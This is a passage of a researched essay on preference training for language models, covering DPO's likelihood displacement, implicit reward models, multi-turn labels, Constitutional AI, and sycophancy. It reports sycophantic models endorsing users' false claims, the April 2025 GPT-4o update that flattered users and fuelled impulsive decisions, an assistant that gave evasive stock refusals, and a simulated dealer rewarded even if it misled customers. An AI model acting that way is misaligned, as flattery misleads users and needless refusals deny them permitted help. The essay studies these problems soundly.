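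Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores reversed the effect and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The models were small and trained on little except refusals. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is mostly benign in that setting.

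### Other explanations for the fall

Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues argued that DPO should then make those responses less likely. Averaged over the starting model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the starting model and the policy, so it is negative as soon as the policy has changed. Fine-tuning makes the chosen responses typical of the starting model's output, so their likelihood should fall too. When Rafailov and colleagues ran an experiment without that fine-tuning, the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

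The argument explains why some fall in probability is normal, but not where the lost probability goes. Displacement doesn't require prior fine-tuning, since the single-token experiments produced it in models that hadn't been fine-tuned first.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to DPO's derivation. They prove that the same loss follows from a weaker objective, which penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, if some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best policy cuts the probability of every response in the data to 37% of its starting value or less. With only two responses per prompt, a better unseen response almost certainly exists. The proof concerns the best possible policy, so it doesn't predict what a particular training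 run will do.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another account, which starts from the rejected response. It describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token mainly raises the probability of whichever token is already the most likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. A step of size 1 that pushes down only the last one changes them to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The two middle tokens become less likely although nobody objected to them. With one-token responses, the upward push on the chosen token offsets this effect, but in longer responses the rejected tokens follow different text from the chosen ones, so that push doesn't occur where they appear.

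According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model was already unlikely to write. This suggests that developers should limit the push from these easy pairs, whereas the CHES score suggests avoiding pairs that are too similar. Both mechanisms can operate in the same dataset, and none of these experiments establishes how much each contributes.

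### Later results and attempted fixes

Later studies have reproduced the fall in other settings. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of the chosen response rose slightly and then declined, while that of the rejected response fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar rise and decline in models that process images as well as text.

Pipano and colleagues tracked the likelihood of individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. Summary quality also fell. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries over the starting model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

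A loss called SquaredPO replaces the constant β with β divided by the ratio π/π₀. If a chosen response's probability halves, its coefficient doubles, so a further fall increases the loss more. With this loss, only 4.21% of the falling responses kept falling. The win rate after four passes was 51.0%, which is much better than 34.7% but barely better than no training. After a single pass, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead, though the researchers had not tuned SquaredPO's settings.

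Another common remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) examines what such a term does not protect. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about company filings. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures or dates.

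The added term kept the probability of the chosen responses roughly steady, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap came from making the rejected ones less probable. Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed. But the model also had to sort queries into five categories by writing a single label, a task that no preference pair covered, and its accuracy there fell by 30 percentage points.

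The missing pairs can't fully explain this, because none covered extraction either. Yuan suggests that a bare label suffers most because it is least like the long analyses. This is plausible, but testing three tasks on one small model isn't enough to establish it. Without a run that omits the fine-tuning term, he also can't tell which part of the training caused the damage. The result does show that keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't necessarily preserve other kinds of response.

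Filtering is also in dispute. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied the CHES score to UltraFeedback, a general dataset. Ordinary DPO scored 9.37 on one measure of alignment, compared with 8.13 when the researchers selected 90% of the pairs by CHES score and 6.16 when they selected 50%. This result is consistent with the refusal experiment. If displacement is mostly harmless in general chat, filtering there discards useful comparisons and prevents little harm.

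DPO may do more harm in mathematics than in other tasks. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. It notes that only a few responses to such a problem are correct, so when a correct response loses probability, there are few other correct responses to gain it.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

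A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward gives any response a score. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how implicit and explicit reward models ranked new responses when both were trained on the same pairs, from the same language model and with the same loss. They used three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two types were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit type was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, but only by about 3% on average and 7% at most.

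Razin and colleagues try to explain the gap in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which is also the source of the update formula for explicit reward models. That formula shows that explicit scores carry over to phrasings the network represents similarly. An implicit reward instead depends on the probability of particular words, which compete for the same place in a sentence.

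Suppose a model starts its answer to the debt question with "Repay" 50% of the time, "Clear" 30% and "Invest" 20%. The rater picks an answer that starts with "Repay" over one that starts with "Invest". If training changes only the output layer, raising the logit for "Repay" by 1 and lowering the logit for "Invest" by 1, the probabilities become about 78% for "Repay", 17% for "Clear" and 4% for "Invest". "Clear" means much the same as "Repay" here, but its probability has almost halved and its implicit reward is negative. An explicit reward model that represented the two words similarly would have scored "Clear" higher after training on the same choice.

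The full update formula sums such effects over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in either training response. When the new response resembles the chosen one, matching tokens help it, but different tokens can hurt it, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed internal states, an implicit reward model does no better than chance at choosing between two tokens that never appeared in training, however well the network represents their meaning.

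Tests with reworded responses agree with the theory. In the earlier test with expressions of agreement and disagreement, explicit reward models made no mistakes on the paraphrases, while implicit ones were correct on only 2% of them. That is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the preference for the new wording. The test was deliberately narrow, however.

The realistic tests produced smaller gaps. Razin and colleagues trained both types on UltraFeedback and on a dataset of mathematical solutions, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy.

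| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat pairs | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

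Explicit reward models also lost accuracy on paraphrases and translations, so they don't respond only to meaning. Implicit reward models trained on chat did better than explicit ones at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage. They also found a large gap on new chat pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found none, so the size of the difference probably depends on the models and training settings.

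A rival explanation is that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must make good responses likely as well as recognise them, and writing a correct solution is often harder than checking one. Razin and colleagues reject this because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. With β = 1, a correct answer's reward can exceed a wrong one's by two points if the correct answer's probability rises about sevenfold and the wrong one's doesn't change. If the starting model would write the correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can recognise it reliably and still almost never write it.

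One experiment tested whether a model must be able to generate a correct answer to recognise one. It used a puzzle in which a route through a network must visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but generated no valid routes. This refutes the idea that recognising requires generating, although it doesn't rule out other contributing causes.

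### When do DPO and a reward model spread credit differently?

After training on the debt pair, a reward model may score a reworded version of A higher, while DPO may make that version less likely, because raising the probability of A's words lowers the probability of the words that could replace them. The difference should be greatest when the pairs contain a narrow range of phrasings. If the chosen responses phrase the same advice in many ways, a new version will share more words with them, and DPO is more likely to extend the preference to it.

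The methods also differ when the two responses are similar. The size of a reward model's update depends on the difference between its internal representations of the two responses, so two near-identical refusals change its scores very little. DPO, however, can make both refusals less likely and compliance more likely. Reinforcement learning offers some protection because the reward model scores the policy's new responses, whereas basic DPO does not evaluate them. If the policy begins to comply with unsafe requests, the reward model can give those responses low scores, as long as it learned from other pairs that refusing is better.

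Developers can give DPO a similar check by having the policy write new responses, ranking them and training on the resulting pairs. How much this helps can depend on what does the ranking. Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds on a 2-billion-parameter model whose win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. The win rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward model chose the winners, but only to 11.1% when the policy's implicit reward, trained on the same original pairs, chose them.

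## What does a choice made within a conversation say about the conversation?

A rater who compares two replies in the middle of a conversation judges them against everything said so far. Suppose the user in the debt example accepted A's offer of a budget. At turn five, they find that they can spare $400 a month and announce that they will put half of it into shares. Reply D calls this a balanced choice and sets out a monthly plan. Reply E recommends putting all $400 towards the debt, as A did, and asks the user to check the card's actual rate. The rater picks E, and the choice could rest on any of three things:

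- The reply itself. E's advice is sound if the card really charges 22%.
- Its fit with the earlier turns. E is consistent with A's advice, while D reverses it without explanation.
- Where it takes the conversation. E's question should bring out a fact that has been missing since the first message.

A rater who cared only about consistency would have picked E even if A's advice had been wrong. A rater who cared about the conversation's direction had to guess how the user would answer, because nobody had seen the sixth turn yet.

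### How developers turn conversations into pairs

Developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply, according to Lambert, but some collect one at every turn. The conversation then continues from the chosen reply, as it did for Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. A five-turn conversation collected this way yields five pairs of replies. The context for the first pair is the user's opening message, and for the fifth it is the whole conversation through the user's fifth message.

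Developers mask the earlier turns, meaning they exclude them from the loss, so each pair trains the model only on the two replies the rater compared. In DPO, the loss for the fifth pair contains the probabilities of D and E given the conversation, but not the probability of A. Even without masking, the pushes on A's words would cancel, as they do for any opening that two replies share. A reward model reads the whole conversation, but credit or blame for the earlier turns cancels when the replies are compared, just as a flaw in both replies does.

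Choosing E at turn five therefore neither rewards nor penalises A. If the rater now realises A should have asked about the rate, the label can't record this, and the pair from turn one still counts in A's favour.

The earlier turns affect which situations the model learns to handle. Each conversation continues from the chosen reply, so no later pair follows a reply like B, and the model gets little training in recovering from a bad reply. Long conversations also contribute more pairs than short ones. Lambert warns that developers need to split conversations carefully to avoid biasing the data.

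### Training on histories that the model did not write

Once a model is in use, its later replies follow its own earlier ones, but the histories in its training data usually come from an older model. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this mismatch as covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it later receives. For example, if training makes a model offer budgets more often, its conversations will soon contain more budgets than the training histories did, and few training pairs will show how to continue such conversations.

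Their method, REFUEL, trains the policy on its own conversations:

1. The policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two replies, y and y′, to the same history x and continues the conversation from each.
3. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. Training fits the policy so that (1/η) × [log(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) − log(π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x))] is close to the difference between the two scores.

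The expression in the last step is DPO's difference in implicit rewards, with 1/η in place of β, but REFUEL fits it to a difference in scores rather than to a choice. One pair of conversations is weak evidence about the two replies because the later turns may go well or badly by chance, but these effects average out over many pairs.

Gao and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a larger Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's in 500 conversations. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

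| Training method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on last replies, with histories and replies from the dataset | 51.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO on last replies, with histories from the dataset and the policy's own replies | 56.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO on last replies, with the policy's own histories and replies | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
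| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

From the second turn onwards, the model trained entirely on the dataset did worse than it had before training. The second and third rows differ only in who wrote the histories, which made a difference of two points. With two other algorithms, the same change added three to four points. So the mismatch in histories matters, but DPO gained more, about six points, when the policy wrote the replies being compared. Each figure for a single turn has a margin of error of about four points, so the averages are more reliable than any one cell.

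### Labels on whole conversations

A rater could instead compare two finished conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* with the example of a clarifying question. A direct answer is usually better than a question, but not if the chatbot lacks the information to answer well. A rater can't easily tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. In the debt example, a first reply that only asked about the rate would look less helpful than A. If the user then said the card was in a 0% introductory period, the question would have prevented bad advice.

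They tested the idea with language models playing a teacher and a student. Gemini Ultra, another language model, supplied the preferences using a description of a good lesson. It compared whole lessons for one version of the teacher, and for another it compared two replies at a single turn, taking into account their effect on the lesson.

With ordinary RLHF, the teacher trained on whole lessons won 82% of comparisons against the one trained on single turns when the models had 3 billion parameters, but only 55% when they had 770 million. An algorithm that compared lessons directly, without first converting preferences into scores, won 95% and 72% against the same single-turn teachers. The experiment shows that algorithms can use such labels, but because no people took part, it doesn't show that human raters can judge long conversations reliably.

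In another variant, the judge saw how the lesson would end after each single reply before comparing the replies. Training on whole lessons still won, by 59% to 41% according to a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the lesson.

A conversation-level label doesn't show which turns led to it. If a ten-turn conversation about debt ends well, simple methods reinforce all ten replies, even if one contains a wrong sum. A label on one turn applies only to that reply but may not reflect its consequences.

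An outcome also doesn't show whether the rater would approve of how it was achieved. In a second test, Lang and colleagues trained a simulated car dealer to sell at the highest price. A dealer who misled the customer would get the same reward as an honest one who reached the same price.

### Finding the turn that mattered

Work since 2024 has tried to score each turn separately while still accounting for how the conversation ends. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) train a model on logged conversations to predict a conversation's outcome from its history and the next reply. They then use that prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn GRPO. If similar conversations succeeded 70% of the time when the assistant asked about the rate and 50% when it didn't, asking would earn a higher reward even though the question solves nothing by itself.

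The researchers then deploy the improved policy, collect new conversations and repeat the process. This approach outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn methods in six simulated negotiation settings. But the predictions are reliable only for the kinds of reply in the logs.

Emotional-support research also gets turn-level evidence from simulated users. *EIBench* (2026) updates a simulated user's emotional state after every reply and uses each change as the reward for that turn. *MICA* (2026) combines immediate rewards like these with rewards from the rest of the conversation. Immediate rewards make it easier to credit the reply that eased the debtor's shame, but a reply that approved of a bad investment might ease that shame too.

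Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) describes training in which the user reveals a question piece by piece. In some conversations an essential piece never arrives, and the training rewards the model for declining to answer. A rater looking at only one turn might mark that response down as unhelpful.

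### When the user has already given an opinion

The context often includes the user's own opinion, such as the plan to put half the money into shares. A model is sycophantic if it endorses such an opinion when it should correct or question it. Preference data could teach sycophancy even if every rater chose well. Users are often right, and a rater who picks a reply that confirms a correct claim may be choosing it for its accuracy. If training then rewards agreement in general, it extends the choice beyond what the rater judged.

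Raters may also favour agreement for its own sake. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this preference as a possible source of sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three of the datasets described earlier. A language model sorted the user's claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and rated how much each response agreed with them. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

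| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable responses is modest. When two responses differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and LMArena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than LMArena, where the largest gap they list is for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. But the two responses on LMArena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

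### From a preference for agreement to a sycophantic model

A small preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a model goes along with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply half a point above every correction. With β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the model had agreed 1% of the time at first, the rate would rise to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, agreement increases if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

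The overall win rate isn't enough to predict which kind of reply a reward model will score higher on average. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time in 90% of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where agreeing is dangerous. They win 54% of the time overall, yet a reward model that fits these rates gives them a slightly lower average score than the replies they compete against, because their large score deficit in the dangerous cases outweighs their small advantage in the rest.

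Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

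Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

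These results weaken the claim that raters are mainly to blame, but preference judgments may still contribute. Developers often use existing models to write SFT examples, and those models may have learned to agree from earlier preference training. Also, the preference labels for one of the three models, Tülu 3, came largely from AI judges, so we can learn little about human raters from its results.

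Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that how often models adopt a user's opinion depends on where it appears in the conversation. They gave models multiple-choice questions and suggested a wrong answer with the sentence "I think the answer is X". When the sentence came before the question, models that had gone through SFT and later training switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When it came after they had answered, they switched on 61–100%.

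Base models, which have had neither SFT nor preference training, were also influenced by claims placed before the question. But they mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas later versions often changed theirs. Tülu 3 changed its answers most after SFT, and DPO reduced this. OLMo 2, another open model, changed its answers more after every stage. Yao and colleagues tested mainly small models that answered with a single letter, so models that reason first may behave differently.

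### Should users rate answers to their own prompts?

In a live conversation, the person who chooses between replies has usually written the message they answer. People bring their own mistaken beliefs to the prompts they write, and they may prefer a reply that repeats those mistakes. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent ratings.

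Lambert attributes a similar concern to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, but notes that the conversation can't continue in real time if someone else has to rate each reply. Independent raters could still judge the conversation afterwards, though they would know less about what the user needed.

The datasets compared by Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't show whether writing the prompt makes raters prefer responses that agree with them, because raters wrote at least some of the prompts in all three. Community Alignment's small gap does suggest that any such effect need not be strong. Using independent raters doesn't guarantee unbiased judgments either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people working under the same conditions may share a bias, which checks of agreement between raters would miss.

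### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published two explanations, the fuller of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

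The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI treated these clicks as evidence of a reply's quality, and considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The user has typically seen only one reply, so the click doesn't show that they would prefer it to a more candid one. They also click before they know how the advice will work out. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a risky plan may simply have enjoyed the praise.

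According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the split becomes 60% to 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, although neither signal's scores have changed.

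Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Those reactions were a poor check on the new reward because they could share its bias. People who enjoy flattery may both click thumbs-up and prefer the flattering version in a trial.

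In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That could capture consequences that a thumbs-up misses, but it wouldn't identify which replies caused them, and some users might stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

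OpenAI reported the new reward, the test results and the decision to launch as facts about its own process, but it was more tentative about the cause. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed together. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a related setting, where placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

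## What does an AI judge's choice under a written principle endorse?

When an AI judge works from a constitution, someone has written down what it should look for. A human rater's pick or a ChatGPT user's thumbs-up comes without a written criterion for that particular choice. But the training label still records only which response the AI judge preferred, and different judges can interpret the same criterion differently.

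### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They were unhappy with their earlier assistant, which often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. They also objected that nobody could read tens of thousands of labels and work out their combined effect. They replaced the human labels about harm with 16 written principles for each of the method's two stages.

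The first stage uses critique and revision:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its own answer under that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. In the example, it now advises against the hack because it invades the neighbour's privacy.
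4. The researchers repeat this with newly drawn principles, making four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The second stage replaces the human rater:

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
2. The researchers draw one of the 16 principles in the second list. They show it to a judge model with the conversation and the two responses, marked (A) and (B).
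3. They read off the probabilities that the judge gives to the two answers and rescale them to add up to 1. If the judge gives (A) 80%, the label is 0.8.
4. A reward model trains on these labels together with 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response.
5. The policy then goes through reinforcement learning against that reward model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels about harm. The resulting models also almost never evaded a question. The comparison favoured them somewhat, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive one, while the older training labels came from workers without that instruction.

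### What reaches the reward model

Training starts to discard the principles in the first stage, because the model imitates the revisions without seeing the critiques. One principle concerns whether an answer is suitable for young children. In an example about theft and the cost of groceries, the critique under this principle was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for them, and the next revision no longer mentioned crime. A model that imitates this revision learns to give the gentler answer to adults too, because the training text doesn't show that the change was made for children.

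In the second stage, the reward model receives the prompt, the two responses and the judge's probability, but not the principle. The loss for one pair is

L = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

where q is the judge's probability for the first response and d is that response's lead in score. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so a label of 0.8 calls for a lead of 1.4 points. This treats the judge's confidence as the size of the difference. A judge could be almost certain that one response is slightly more polite, and the reward model would learn a large lead.

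Bai and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning before it chose, but the reward model still received only a number. Writing the reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0% or 100% for every verdict, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which improved the results. At that limit, the losing response scores 0.4 points lower than the winner, whether it helped with a crime or only sounded preachy.

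### Two principles that rank the same pair oppositely

Suppose the user in the debt example asks whether to overstate their income to get a cheaper loan and pay off the card. Response F is warm and understanding, and says that many people round their income up. Response G says only that this would be fraud and that the user shouldn't do it.

Under one of the 16 principles, the judge looks for the response with "the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner". Under another, it considers "whether each response encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity". A judge could reasonably pick F under the first and G under the second. Two of the 16 principles are mainly about manner, and the other 14 all mention harm or ethics in some form. The table assumes the judge gives F 90% under each of the two and 10% under each of the 14.

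| Principle used for the label | Judge's probability for F | Lead the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cordial manner | 90% | F by 2.2 points |
| Illegal or unethical activity | 10% | G by 2.2 points |
| Any of the 16, drawn at random | 20% on average | G by 1.4 points |

Each pair gets one label under one principle, so this pair has a one-in-eight chance of a label that favours F. Over many similar pairs, the reward model fits the labels best by predicting the average in the last row. It can't improve on this by using more information from the prompt, because the principle is drawn at random and the prompt doesn't indicate which one the judge used.

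G is ahead here, but the size of its lead depends on how many of the 16 sentences happen to be about manner. Two are, so manner has one-eighth of the weight. If eight were, F and G would tie, even without any principle stating that politeness matters as much as fraud. The human comparisons add another criterion, helpfulness, and supply about 42% of all the pairs.

Pooling has advantages too. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using a single one. Many of the principles are about harm and differ mainly in wording, so they may rarely conflict seriously, and averaging evens out odd readings of any one of them. A written list is also much easier to change than a set of human labels. When the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, the model's behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only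 by reading samples.

Even so, training extended the judge's choices in ways that no principle called for. Over-trained models added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy". That reassurance might suit someone in distress. It probably spread because the reward model had learned to score it highly in any sensitive conversation.

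### Recovering principles from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. They start with a set of choices and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
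2. The algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which response it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to predict the labels. It ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones.

The researchers tested the method on AlpacaEval's human choices, using 65 pairs to extract a constitution and another 65 to test it. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these choices, so a constitution didn't improve its predictions. They then reversed every label, so that GPT-4o would normally disagree with most of them. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. A constitution can therefore change a judge's verdicts a great deal, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model,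 did no better than chance on the reversed labels with the same constitutions.

A constitution can reproduce raters' choices without explaining them. Findeis and colleagues stress that raters may never have used the extracted principles, and that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well. For example, some of the constitutions extracted from AlpacaEval's original labels favour verbose or redundant responses. Few raters would accept that as their reason. Length may have accompanied something they liked, and matching the labels can't separate features that occur together.

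### Does a constitution fix what a label means?

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list of principles doesn't by itself determine a choice. Someone or something must decide which response each principle favours, then combine those verdicts into one label. Constitutional methods are meant to let anyone learn what the labels stand for by reading the principles, but the labels also depend on these two steps.

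They tested both steps with principles that six language models extracted from three datasets of human choices. To study how verdicts combine, they compared two procedures. In one, a model read the whole constitution and picked a response. In the other, the model applied each principle separately, and the majority verdict decided the choice. To study the verdicts themselves, they had different models apply the same principle to the same pair.

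| What the researchers compared | How often the results agreed |
|---|---|
| A model reading the whole list and a majority vote of its principles | 73.4% |
| Two different models applying the same principle | 72.2% |
| The same model applying the same principle twice | 80.5% |

Random choices would agree about half the time. The last two rows count only cases in which the principle was judged relevant in both readings, and models disagreed about relevance 17% of the time.

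The figures support Clifford and colleagues' claim that the choice of judge matters, but much of the disagreement between models comes from each model's inconsistency with itself. A single model reversed its own verdict about 20% of the time, and switching models raised the disagreement rate by only about eight points. Some of that increase comes from the smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, and leaving it out raises agreement between models to about 75%. Inconsistency within one judge is as much a problem for interpreting a label as a difference between judges.

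In the loan example, the label depends on how the principles are combined. With the verdicts assumed above, a majority vote always picks G, by 14 principles to two. A rule that ranks cordiality first picks F. Drawing one principle at random, as Bai and colleagues did, usually picks G but sometimes picks F. If a judge reads all 16 principles together, the label depends on how much weight it gives each one, and those weights aren't written anywhere in the text.

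Better drafting helps with part of this. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles and rewrote others using examples where those principles had failed. The rewritten principles often state exceptions, for example that a response should give concrete details unless the user asks for brevity. Agreement between the whole-list judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, but agreement between models barely changed, at 73.0%.

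Different models also extract different constitutions from the same choices. On PRISM, the principles DeepSeek v3.1 found reproduced 65.7% of unseen choices, and GPT-4o mini's reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles favour responses that express understanding of the user's concern and attend to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's favour practical advice about cash flow and responses that avoid mentioning earlier recipe failures. An auditor's idea of what PRISM's raters valued would therefore depend on which list they saw.

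These results may exaggerate the problem for constitutions that people write. The principle about recipe failures is a poor example, and developers can draft more carefully, explain their terms and add examples. The models tested were also much weaker than the best available in 2026. But the gap in the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages. A constitution narrows what a label can mean, as GPT-4o's results on the reversed labels show. To interpret the label fully, readers also need to know which model judged, what it read and how it weighed conflicting principles.

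### Constitutions and specifications in 2026

Leading developers now publish documents that differ a good deal from a list of 16 sentences. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

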